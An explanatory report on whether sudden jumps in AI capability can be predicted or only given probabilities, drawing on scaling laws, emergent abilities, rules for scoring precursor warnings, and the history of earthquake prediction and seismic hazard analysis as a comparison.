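# Whether sudden jumps in AI capability can be forecast or only given probabilities

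## What counts as a jump, a precursor and a forecast

A capability jump is an improvement in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend implied. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have shown several. In one well-known case, models of many sizes failed almost completely at adding three-digit numbers, and then a much larger one got most of the sums right. A leading developer now spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a new system, so it has reason to ask before training starts whether anyone can forecast what the model will suddenly be able to do, or only estimate how likely a jump is.

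Developers need to prepare differently for jumps they can forecast and jumps for which they have only probabilities. Some jumps may have a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the jump and can be used to predict whether or when it will occur. A developer can watch for a precursor and wait to act until it appears. Without one, the developer has to prepare in advance, with only estimated odds and no date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities. It added that researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains are.

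### Training, loss and seeds

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers do not program in the rules of grammar or addition, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Later stages, together called post-training, refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

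Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this guessing game. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. Lower is better. As developers add computing power ("compute"), data and parameters, the average falls along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used

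L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute, L is the final loss, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from fitting the formula to small runs (b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows). OpenAI fitted it to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately, shortly after the run began. Scaling laws have held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but Bengio and colleagues stress that they are regularities in past data and could break down beyond it.

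People care about how well a model performs tasks rather than about its loss, and developers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores can jump while loss falls smoothly, partly because loss is an average over everything the model predicts. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out that any one task is a tiny part of what a model produces, and compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. As an invented example, if one token in a million belongs to an arithmetic answer, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to almost zero, the overall loss falls by only 0.000005. That change is too small to see on the loss curve, even though the model has gone from failing at arithmetic to solving it.

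The scoring rule can make a jump in scores even sharper. Suppose each problem in a benchmark has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Researchers disagree about how many reported jumps result from this kind of scoring.

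Published loss figures from real systems look just as undramatic. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, summarises an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and places the arrival of transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at a loss below 0.8.

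Chance also plays a part. A random seed is the number that sets the random elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed may make little difference to a model's average performance on familiar kinds of text but still determine whether it gains a particular ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds on counting and addition, then tested them on longer sequences than any in training. On the counting task, with the same data and training settings, some seeds gave steady improvement as the models grew and others gave a sudden breakthrough.

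### Jumps in scale, in training and in time

People use "jump" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from mixing them up.

A jump along model scale appears when researchers compare finished models from small to large. An ability that jumps this way, from near chance level in smaller models to well above it in larger ones, is called an "emergent ability." Wei and Bommasani introduced the idea to a general audience in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), and added that extrapolating from the smaller models does not predict the rise. In the addition example, Ganguli and colleagues report that models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. The family has no model between those last two, so the data don't show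 how steep the rise was.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that "emergent" in complexity science refers to a new and simpler description of a system's behaviour, whether or not the change is abrupt. They also ask what "cannot be predicted" means here, which seems the more useful complaint. When extrapolating from small models' scores fails to predict a jump, some other measurement might still have predicted it.

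A jump within a training run is a sudden change in a single model during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such changes in Pythia, a public family of models with snapshots saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One test gave the model a sequence of numbers that began to repeat and asked for the next number. The probability of the correct answer stayed very small, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next, a gap of at most 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. The timing depended on the seed. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models made it earlier on average.

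Another kind of jump, the one the public sees, happens in calendar time across the systems that companies release. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems, out of roughly 4,000 that it had given to a model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% of the 372 were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. For mathematicians outside the company, this happened in a day. But a release date is weak evidence of whether the ability itself arrived abruptly, since a company can collect results for months and publish them together. A calendar jump also doesn't require a new model. Bengio and colleagues mention that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

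Evidence about one kind of jump may not apply to another. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a company that waits two years between models could use 25 times as much compute for the next one. An ability that improves smoothly with scale would then look like a sudden jump to the public. Repeated small runs can show the chance of success rising gradually with size, but a company that trains one large model sees only one outcome. A warning sign that appears during a training run, however reliable, can help the company decide whether to stop or add safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the decision to start the run.

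### Prediction, probabilistic forecast and probability bound

Seismologists define these words strictly. The US Geological Survey's public explainer, *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, requires a prediction to give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. Requiring all three excludes statements that are bound to come true. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* gives the example of predicting an earthquake "tomorrow at 7:45 AM", which is worthless because it will almost certainly be correct somewhere in the world.

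For AI, a prediction states within narrow limits which ability will jump, by how much, and at what date or level of training. "The next model will surprise its makers at something" fails in the same way as the 7:45 earthquake example. Pachocki's essay comes closer. According to Huxiu, it suggests that another abrupt change may come at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but it does not specify the ability or the size of the change.

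OpenAI's work on GPT-4 did meet the standard, though it predicted the continuation of a visible trend rather than a jump. Before training ended, OpenAI registered predictions of the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Most of the predictions were accurate. But the method works only on problems that every smaller model solves at least once in many attempts, and OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems altogether. The method therefore can't predict performance on problems that small models never solve, which are where a jump would come from.

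A probabilistic forecast asks for less: a stated chance that an event of a given kind and size occurs in a given window. The simplest version starts from a hazard rate, written λ, which is the chance of an event per unit of exposure given that it has not happened yet. Exposure, written t, is whatever the rate is counted over, such as years or model releases. Cut the window into many short slices, each with the same small chance of an event. The chance of getting through all of them without one approaches exp(−λt), so the chance of at least one event is

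P = 1 − exp(−λt)

Suppose jumps of some size arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year. Over three years, the expected number of jumps (λt) is 0.6, and the chance of at least one (P) is about 45%. Adding 20% three times would give 60%, which is too high because it counts three-year periods with several jumps more than once. USGS describes the same procedure for earthquakes, which is to take the average historical rate, assume it stays constant, and convert it into a chance over the coming years.

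The constant rate is a strong assumption, and so is the choice of exposure. If jumps come with new models and companies start releasing them twice as often, the rate per release stays the same while the rate per year doubles.

Often the data don't support even a single number, and it is more honest to give a probability bound, which is an upper or lower limit on the chance of a jump, given the data and stated assumptions. Suppose developers release twenty models and none shows a jump of the size in question. If every release has the same independent chance p of a jump, the probability of seeing none in twenty releases is (1 − p)²⁰, which is below 5% only if p is above about 14%. The record therefore supports an upper bound of about 14% per release at 95% confidence, which is far from showing that jumps don't happen.

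### How to score a warning

A claimed precursor should be scored like any other forecast, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets out rules for doing this on training runs. The event is the first time a run crosses a fixed score. The forecaster sees the run only up to the present and may raise one alarm. An alarm before the event is a hit, and the time between them is the lead time. An event with no alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without an event that drew an alarm, so measuring it requires runs in which the ability never appears.

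A forecast's lead time needs to be reported alongside its accuracy. In Howe's experiments, a rule based on training loss ranked the runs by when they jumped just as well as a signal from inside the network did. But its median lead was 50 training steps, compared with 975 for the internal signal, so the rule was detecting jumps as they happened.

Promising precursors tend to fail because they raise false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training runs contain a jump, and that each of three signals appears before all 10.

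| Signal | Alarms in the 10 runs with a jump | Alarms in the 990 runs without one | False-alarm rate | Chance of a jump after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 891 | 90% | 1.1% |
| Occasional | 10 | 99 | 10% | 9% |
| Rare | 10 | 10 | 1% | 50% |

Someone who studied only the 10 jumps would call all three signals perfect. Yet the chance of a jump in a run picked blindly is already 1%, and an alarm from the common signal raises it to 1.1%. (Its absence does rule a jump out, but it is absent in only 99 runs of the 1,000.)

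Howe studied a pattern that forms inside small networks before they learn to continue a sequence by copying from earlier in the text. In one artificial language, the pattern gave no false alarms across ten runs in which the copying ability could not develop. Howe then built a language in which the pattern was useful for another reason, and it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was blocked. Supposed earthquake precursors also give false alarms. USGS lists swarms of small earthquakes, radon in local water and odd animal behaviour among them, and notes that most of these signs often occur with no earthquake afterwards. About 5% of earthquakes precede a larger one nearby within a week, so treating every earthquake as a prediction of a larger one would be wrong 19 times in 20, though the 5% may well be worth knowing as a probability.

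Forecasts given as probabilities also need to be checked for calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster says 20%, the event should happen about a fifth of the time. Calibration is necessary, but it is fairly easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. A forecaster who said 1% for every run in the table would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell one run from another. Calibration also takes a long time to test when events are rare.

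Earthquakes are the natural comparison for jumps in AI capability because they also come suddenly, and because governments paid for a long search for precursors, including on a heavily instrumented stretch of the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield, California. When the search didn't find reliable precursors, much of the effort moved to estimating probabilities, so seismology has a record of both approaches.

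## The search for earthquake precursors

In the 1960s and 1970s the governments of the United States, China, Japan and the Soviet Union funded large programmes to predict earthquakes. *The complex dynamics of earthquake fault systems* (Rundle, Stein and colleagues, 2021) traces these programmes to two reasonable ideas.

One idea was that rock changes measurably before it breaks. In the laboratory, rock under growing stress develops tiny cracks before it fractures. If the same happens around a fault, the cracks should slow seismic waves passing through the rock, and water seeping into the cracks should later speed the waves up again. The cracks should also release radon, a radioactive gas that forms naturally in rock, and change how well the ground conducts electricity. Researchers reported all these changes before real earthquakes. In some cases, the ratio between the speeds of two kinds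 of seismic wave had apparently fallen by as much as 10%.

The other idea was the seismic cycle. The Earth's plates move steadily, so strain builds up on a stuck fault between earthquakes. The next part of a major fault to break should therefore be a "seismic gap", a stretch that has gone a long time without an earthquake.

Seismologists had a mechanism and laboratory results, and reports from the field seemed to agree with both. They expected to make routine predictions within a decade, as Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* recounts. Some politicians went further, including Senator Alan Cranston of California, who told reporters that the technology for a reliable prediction system was "already at hand".

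One early embarrassment was a 1975 report that land at Palmdale, California, along the San Andreas Fault, had risen by 30 to 45 centimetres. The director of the US Geological Survey (USGS) warned of a great earthquake, "possibly within the next decade", that might kill up to 12,000 people. The reported uplift also helped persuade the US government to set up a national earthquake programme.

The earthquake never came, and the uplift turned out to be a measurement error. Surveyors had measured heights by sighting along a chain of marked rods. Air bends light, which made hills look too low, but less so when the rods were closer together. Surveyors had shortened their sight lines from one survey to the next, so the hills appeared to grow. Some surveys also used a faulty rod, and analysts had mistaken sinking ground at nearby Saugus, where people had pumped out water, for a rise in the land around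 it. More measurements of the same kind would not have averaged out these errors, because they all biased the result in the same direction.

### Haicheng and Tangshan

China's programme had the one celebrated success. On 4 February 1975 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or badly damaged almost 90% of the buildings in Haicheng, a north-eastern city of 90,000 people. Officials had evacuated much of the population that day. A USGS account called the prediction "an extraordinary achievement" and estimated that such an earthquake, on a freezing evening, might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties. *The Haicheng, China, earthquake of 4 February, 1975* (Adams, 1976) presented it as the first major earthquake that anyone had predicted.

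Early reports added that very few people had died, but *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, a much-debated 1997 article by Geller, Jackson and colleagues, cites an official Chinese publication from 1988 that gives 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. Those figures are still low for a city in ruins, so the evacuation may still have worked, but they show that the early reports were unreliable. There was a political reason for this, since China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and a visiting American delegation found that belief in earthquake prediction had become a test of loyalty to the party.

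It is also unclear how much the prediction relied on the ground deformation, groundwater levels and odd animal behaviour that Chinese sources mention. A swarm of small earthquakes began more than 24 hours before the main one, and many were strong enough for residents to feel. Geller and colleagues suggest that some people may have left their homes without any official warning. Seismologists call these smaller earthquakes foreshocks, but they can use the name only after the larger earthquake has happened.

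Later researchers disagreed about how much credit the Haicheng forecasters deserved. In 2006 Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues used formerly classified documents to reconstruct what officials had done. They considered the prediction legitimate, according to the geology blog post *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (Highly Allochthonous, 2006). *Seismological Studies of the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* (1982), by Chinese seismologists looking for a reusable rule, reports some "possible indications" of precursors, but these were still very far from what they wanted.

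Officials issued no prediction before a magnitude 7.8 earthquake hit Tangshan on 28 July 1976. Geller and colleagues put the deaths at 240,000 or more, and Rundle and colleagues mention reports of as many as 600,000. In August, a warning in Kwangtung province led people to sleep in tents for two months, but no earthquake came.

So the best-known cases are one hit, one miss and one false alarm. Nobody outside China has been able to establish how many other warnings there were. The record is impressive if Haicheng was one of three warnings, but chance may explain the success if it was one of a hundred.

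Some researchers still think that both earthquakes were preceded by warning signs. *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) pools nine kinds of reported anomaly, from gravity to radon in wells, and finds that their number accelerated before each earthquake. It uses only data that people reportedly had at the time, which is an improvement on most such work, but the analysis was done with the knowledge that both earthquakes had happened. For the acceleration to serve as a warning, the same count would need to stay flat in places and years without an earthquake. Observers who expect an earthquake may also report more anomalies.

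### Parkfield

American seismologists designed a better test at Parkfield, a town of about 20 people on the San Andreas Fault. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) noted that earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. They gave the mean interval as 21.9 ± 3.1 years, where 3.1 years is the uncertainty in the mean. The intervals themselves were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about 7 years.

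The 1934 earthquake was the odd one out. Bakun and Lindh proposed that a cluster of smaller shocks had set it off a decade early, before the fault reached its usual breaking point, and that the fault had then returned to its schedule. In support, they noted that the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are twice the mean interval. Their model allowed an occasional early earthquake but no late ones. They numbered the six earthquakes in order, left out the fifth, and fitted a line to the rest:

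T = 21.71n + 1836.2

Here T is the year and n is the earthquake's place in the sequence. For the seventh earthquake the fit gave 1988.0 ± 5.2 years at 95% confidence, so it should have struck before 1993.

That narrow window depends heavily on leaving out the 1934 earthquake. The same regression on all six dates gives roughly 1983 ± 17 years, which is too wide to be of much use. Bakun and Lindh's explanation for 1934 may be correct, but they settled on it after seeing the dates, and the 95% figure doesn't account for the chance that it was wrong.

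They knew that the interval was shaky. In a note at the end of the paper they called its significance "extremely limited", because it rested on so few earthquakes, and they gave two other estimates. One came from a separate analysis of long-term probabilities. The other assumed a constant hazard rate of one earthquake per 21.9 years, with no cycle at all. For the 8.2 years between the start of 1985 and the spring of 1993, that gives

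P = 1 − exp(−8.2/21.9) ≈ 31%

| Assumption | Chance of an earthquake by spring 1993 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Regular cycle, 1934 left out | 95% | 5% |
| Long-term probability analysis | 67% | 33% |
| Constant hazard rate | 31% | 69% |

No earthquake occurred in the window. That outcome was about 14 times as likely under the constant rate as under the 95% claim, so it is strong evidence against the regular cycle as Bakun and Lindh fitted it. It was only about twice as likely under the constant rate as under the 67% estimate, so a single window without an earthquake does little to distinguish those two.

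The researchers also looked for precursors, and they had some idea of what to expect. About nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, an irrigation pipe that crossed the fault had broken, perhaps because the fault was already creeping. In both 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the main shock. Scientists therefore surrounded the fault with instruments. Lasers measured distances of 5 to 8 kilometres several times a week and could detect a change of about a millimetre. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect changes of around one part in a billion over a few hours, and wires stretched across the fault recorded slip at the surface. A computer located small earthquakes within minutes, and a paging system alerted the scientists on duty. The project cost about $20 million.

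The earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, eleven years after the prediction window had closed. The instruments were running but recorded nothing unusual beforehand. Bakun, who had co-written the original prediction, concluded with Aagaard and other colleagues in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible.

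Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reject the view held by some that the 2004 earthquake was the predicted one arriving late, because it differed from Bakun and Lindh's description in character as well as timing. They also argue that the prediction was too vague on several points, and that a simple model with no special cycle would have given reason to expect such an earthquake eventually. The arithmetic supports their last point. At a constant rate of one earthquake per 21.9 years, a wait of 38 years or more is not unusual, with a chance of about 17%.

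The evidence against earthquake timetables now extends well beyond Parkfield. Scientific Frontline's *Major earthquakes don’t run to timetable, 6,000-year study reveals* (2026) describes work by the British Antarctic Survey on sediment from a lake in Nepal, where strong shaking leaves a distinct layer. The researchers found about 50 layers from the past 6,000 years, in irregular bursts and lulls. Records from Indonesia, New Zealand, Chile and the north-western United States were irregular too. Zakaria Ghazoui-Schaus, who led the work, calls the idea of an "overdue" earthquake a myth. Because earthquakes come in bursts, a constant rate is only a rough starting point, and modellers of aftershocks and long-term hazard have had to improve on it.

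### The argument of 1997

Long before the Parkfield earthquake, some seismologists had concluded that the search was hopeless, partly because of an expert review. A group of prediction researchers, who wanted precursors to exist, invited their colleagues to nominate the best candidates. They asked for an exact definition of the anomaly, a stated signal-to-noise ratio, detection at more than one station, and full disclosure of failures as well as successes. None of the 31 nominations met all the criteria, but the group put three on a preliminary list anyway. One of the three had been observed before only one earthquake, at one station, and the proposers of another had never counted its false alarms.

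In their 1997 article, Geller and colleagues combined this result with an argument from physics. They held that the Earth's crust is in a state of "self-organised criticality". The standard illustration is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time. The pile steepens until it is close to sliding everywhere, and from then on any new grain may set off a slide of any size. A large slide starts in exactly the same way as a small one, and grows large because of how the grains happen to lie along its path.

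If faults behave like this, every large earthquake begins as a small one that happens to keep going. Whether it does depends on countless details of the rock across a large volume, and no one can measure them. A search for a special state that precedes large earthquakes would then fail because no such state exists. In support, Geller and colleagues noted that earthquake sizes follow one mathematical pattern from tiny tremors up to all but the very largest events. Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, added that small earthquakes occur throughout every seismic zone, so the conditions for starting one exist almost everywhere.

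The seismologist Max Wyss and others objected in *Science* that October, and Jackson, Kagan and their co-authors replied in *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?* (1997). The critics thought Geller and colleagues were "on shaky ground" in saying flatly that earthquakes cannot be predicted. They wanted to continue studying the processes that lead up to fault rupture, in the field and the laboratory, and testing prediction claims statistically.

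The critics had a point about the physics. Self-organised criticality would produce the observed distribution of earthquake sizes, but other processes can too. Laboratory faults also slip slowly before they rupture. *Precursory moment release scales with earthquake magnitude* (2019) goes further and argues that larger earthquakes have larger slow slip beforehand, which contradicts the idea that large and small earthquakes start alike. However, its natural examples are earthquakes where slow slip had already been observed, and it counts all of that slip as preparation. Université Côte d’Azur's *When Small Tremors Trigger Major Earthquakes* (2026) reports experiments in which foreshocks directly affected how the main rupture began. None of this yet shows that anyone could detect the process through kilometres of rock early enough to be useful.

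The other half of the 1997 case rests on the record of failure and needs no theory of faults. Geller and colleagues wrote that it made no practical difference whether prediction was impossible or just "fiendishly difficult", because each failed attempt should lower everyone's estimate of the next one's chances. They were right, but the size of the drop depends on how good the attempts were. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that usable precursors exist, five failed searches should lower that estimate to 3% if each had an even chance of finding a real precursor, but only to 37% if each had a 10% chance. The failure at Parkfield, where the instruments were in place before the earthquake, is therefore stronger evidence than thousands of loose claims.

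The argument from physics is about stressed rock, and there is no particular reason to think it holds for neural networks. The argument from the record could apply to AI too, because it is about how researchers fool themselves, which they can do with any kind of data. Sceptics such as Geller and colleagues still recommended one kind of forecast, statistical estimates of earthquakes over 30 to 100 years, which engineers can use to design buildings.

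### Claims since 1997

Foreshocks are still the most natural candidate. They come before about a quarter of major earthquakes, according to Rundle and colleagues. In 2011 scientists thought that tremors before the 1999 earthquake in Turkey might show how to recognise foreshocks before the main earthquake. Stanford University's *Stanford study casts doubt on the predictive value of earthquake foreshocks* (2018) describes a re-examination of those tremors, which found that they looked just like ordinary earthquakes.

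*Global investigation of foreshock acceleration prior to large earthquakes* reports a worldwide test that added a term for accelerating activity to a standard model of how earthquakes trigger further earthquakes. Significant acceleration came before only 3–4% of large earthquakes, and it also appeared at other times. Ordinary triggering couldn't explain the acceleration, so some other physical process is probably involved, but an alarm based on it would still miss more than 95% of large earthquakes.

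The claim that attracted the most attention came in 2023, from the French geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet. They looked for slow slip on the fault just before it ruptured. GPS stations record ground movement, but the readings are too noisy to show slip of this kind before a single earthquake. The two therefore combined 3,026 recordings from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station they calculated how the ground would move if the fault had already begun to slip, and compared this with how it did move. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, give the combined signal as

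S(t) = Σ u(t)·g / σ²

where u(t) is the measured displacement at a station at time t, g is the expected displacement, σ is the station's noise level, and the sum runs over all stations and earthquakes. The product u·g is positive when the ground moves in the expected direction. Random movements should roughly cancel out, while real slip should add up. For 46 hours the sum wandered about, and in the last two hours it rose. Bletery and Nocquet repeated the calculation for 100,000 sets of random times and found a similar rise in only 0.03% of them.

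Within weeks, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard had an answer, described in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023). GPS stations in one region share some of their errors, for instance from slightly wrong satellite positions. Because of this "common-mode noise", the 3,026 recordings provide much less evidence than 3,026 independent ones would. When Bradley and Hubbard removed this noise, the two-hour rise disappeared.

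Bletery and Nocquet checked this on the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations and confirmed it. But the same correction also removed an artificial slip signal that they had planted in real noise, although with other samples of noise it usually made the planted signal clearer. The rise is also largest when they assume the true location of the earthquakes, and it grew slightly relative to the noise when they added 19 more events. But it weakens a great deal without the three best-recorded earthquakes in the original set. When they shuffled the expected movements among the stations, 6.5% of the shuffles gave a rise at least as large, which is much weaker evidence than 0.03%. They also withdrew a separate claim about an oscillation before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan.

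The slip may be real, but it seems more likely to be noise. Even if it is real, it can't yet be used as a warning, because the signal appears only in an average over dozens of earthquakes, and calculating it requires knowing where each one will strike and which way the fault will move.

A newer test produced a convincing false signal. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023, using 24 stations close to the fault. They found an acceleration in the last few hours before the earthquake, strongest where the earthquake began. It was larger than any acceleration before 192 made-up earthquake times, and it remained after they removed common-mode noise. But the earthquake struck at 01:17 universal time, and the standard software processes each day's data separately,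 which can leave a small step at midnight. When Wang and colleagues processed the days continuously, the signal disappeared. The comparison with made-up times had shown that the rise was unusual but could not identify its cause.

Satellite gravity measurements have not provided a reliable precursor either. Earlier studies suggested that NASA's GRACE satellites detected changes deep underground in the months before the 2010 Maule earthquake in Chile and the Tohoku earthquake. Scientific Frontline's *Researchers find satellite data can’t forecast future tremors* (2026) reports that a team led by Lei Wang of Ohio State University compared several versions of the gravity data with GPS records and found "no solid evidence" of such changes.

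Machine learning has produced a more hopeful result in a trial that tested forecasts made before the earthquakes happened. UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* describes a 30-week competition in China in which the university's system issued weekly forecasts. The system predicted 14 earthquakes to within about 200 miles and at close to the right strength, missed one, and gave eight false warnings.

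The university says that the system correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes, but 14 out of 15 would be 93%. If each week had at most one warning and one earthquake, the 70% matches the share of weeks that the system got right, since 14 weeks with hits and 7 quiet weeks with no warning make 21 out of 30. On that assumption, 15 weeks had no earthquake, and the system gave a warning in 8 of them, a false-alarm rate of 53%. A warning every week would have caught all 15 earthquakes, and half of those warnings would have been right, compared with 64% of the system's.

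The system named a place and a strength, which a blanket warning does not. But a circle with a radius of 200 miles covers about 125,000 square miles, and the university doesn't say how often an earthquake of the right strength would fall inside such a circle by chance. The system also finished first out of about 600 entries, and the winner of a field that large has probably had some luck. Running the same system, unchanged, for another 30 weeks would test its skill much better.

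### Why so many precursors failed

The most basic cause these failures share is that researchers chose the signal after the event. Radon in groundwater rose for months before the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan, and the interval between a geyser's eruptions changed before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Either change may have been a real effect. But if researchers look back over 20 unrelated measurements, each with a 5% chance of looking odd in any given month, there is a 64% chance that at least one looked odd in the month before the earthquake. Readers can't correct for this if they are told only about the measurement that looked odd.

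Definitions of a precursor also shifted. Radon researchers have linked changes in the gas to earthquakes a thousand kilometres away and months later, and with limits that wide they can match almost any change to an earthquake. In Greece, the physicist Panayiotis Varotsos and colleagues have said for decades that they can predict earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground. Other researchers traced some of the signals to industry, and Geller and colleagues complained that the group had never stated its claims in a clearly testable form. They also wrote that each new claim in the field came with new conditions, so a failure never counted against the general idea of precursors.

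Hardly anyone collected negative cases, in which a supposed precursor appeared but no earthquake followed. People remember that a dog behaved strangely the night before an earthquake, but nobody records the same behavior on ordinary days. Instruments do run on ordinary days, and they show that faults often go through unusually busy or quiet periods with no large earthquake afterwards. Seismologists cannot rerun a fault, but AI researchers can train many small networks in which an ability never appears and count the false alarms, as Howe did.

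Finally, many forecasters never worked out how often they would have been right by chance. A group led by the Russian seismologist Vladimir Keilis-Borok used patterns of smaller earthquakes to issue alarms that each covered a large area for months. Only two of roughly twenty alarms could count as hits, and one of those two earthquakes had a 60% chance of happening anyway.

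## Earthquake hazard estimates and their test record

An engineer designing a hospital in California has to decide how much shaking the building should survive over a life that may last 50 years or more, and can do this without knowing the date of the next earthquake. Seismologists used to give engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity at the site. In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, Cornell (1968) objected that these figures were ill-defined and didn't show how quickly the risk falls as the shaking gets stronger, which engineers need to know to weigh the cost of a stronger building against the risk of damage. Cornell proposed what is now called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which gives a yearly rate for every level of shaking.

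A true worst case is also impossible to find. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, points out that someone can always propose a larger earthquake or stronger shaking. A "worst case" is therefore only the most severe case the analyst chose to consider.

### From earthquake counts to a rate of shaking

Analysts first list every source of earthquakes that could damage the site. Some are mapped faults, and others are zones where earthquakes happen without a known fault. For each source, the analysts need the rate of earthquakes of every size, and they usually get it from the Gutenberg–Richter law:

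log₁₀ N = a − bm

Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, and a measures how active the area is. The constant b is close to 1 almost everywhere, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude.

Because of this law, seismologists can use common small earthquakes to estimate the rate of rare large ones. *Evaluating the RELM Test Results* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) gives a = 5.4 and b = 1.0 for southern California, based on earthquakes below magnitude 4 between 1983 and 2000. If these values also hold for larger earthquakes, the region should average one of magnitude 6 or more every four years and one of magnitude 7 or more every 40 years. At that rate, about two earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more would be expected between 1950 and 2025, and there were four. If the estimated rate is right, the chance of four or more is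 about 12%, so the count doesn't contradict the law, but it is a weak check.

A fault's size limits how large an earthquake it can produce, so analysts choose a maximum magnitude for each source, end the line there, and treat anything larger as impossible.

The next step is to go from earthquakes to shaking. Seismologists have fitted formulas to thousands of recordings, which give the typical shaking for an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. The scatter around the typical value is large. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, readings from stations 1 to 3 kilometres from the fault differed more than sixfold. The calculation therefore uses the whole spread of possible shaking. It then adds up the sources:

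R(x) = Σ νᵢ Pᵢ(x)

R(x) is the yearly rate of shaking stronger than x. For each source i, νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes, and Pᵢ(x) is the chance that any given one shakes the site harder than x, averaged over the possible magnitudes and distances.

Baker gives an example of a site near two faults. Fault A produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 kilometres from the site once a century on average. Fault B produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake 20 kilometres away once in 500 years. Baker works through shaking of 0.38 g and 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The same formulas give the row for 0.7 g.

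| Shaking above | Yearly rate from A | Yearly rate from B | Total | Average interval | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 g | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 | 153 years | 28% |
| 0.7 g | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 480 years | 10% |
| 1 g | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 1,340 years | 4% |

The last column gives three points on an exceedance curve, which shows the chance of at least one event of each size or larger in a given period. The middle row is close to the level that many building codes use, which is the shaking that a site has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. Engineers find the matching rate by solving

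0.10 = 1 − exp(−50λ)

which gives λ = −ln(0.9)/50, or 0.0021 a year. That is once in about 475 years on average. It isn't a timetable, and the chance that such shaking occurs at least once in any particular 475 years is only 63%.

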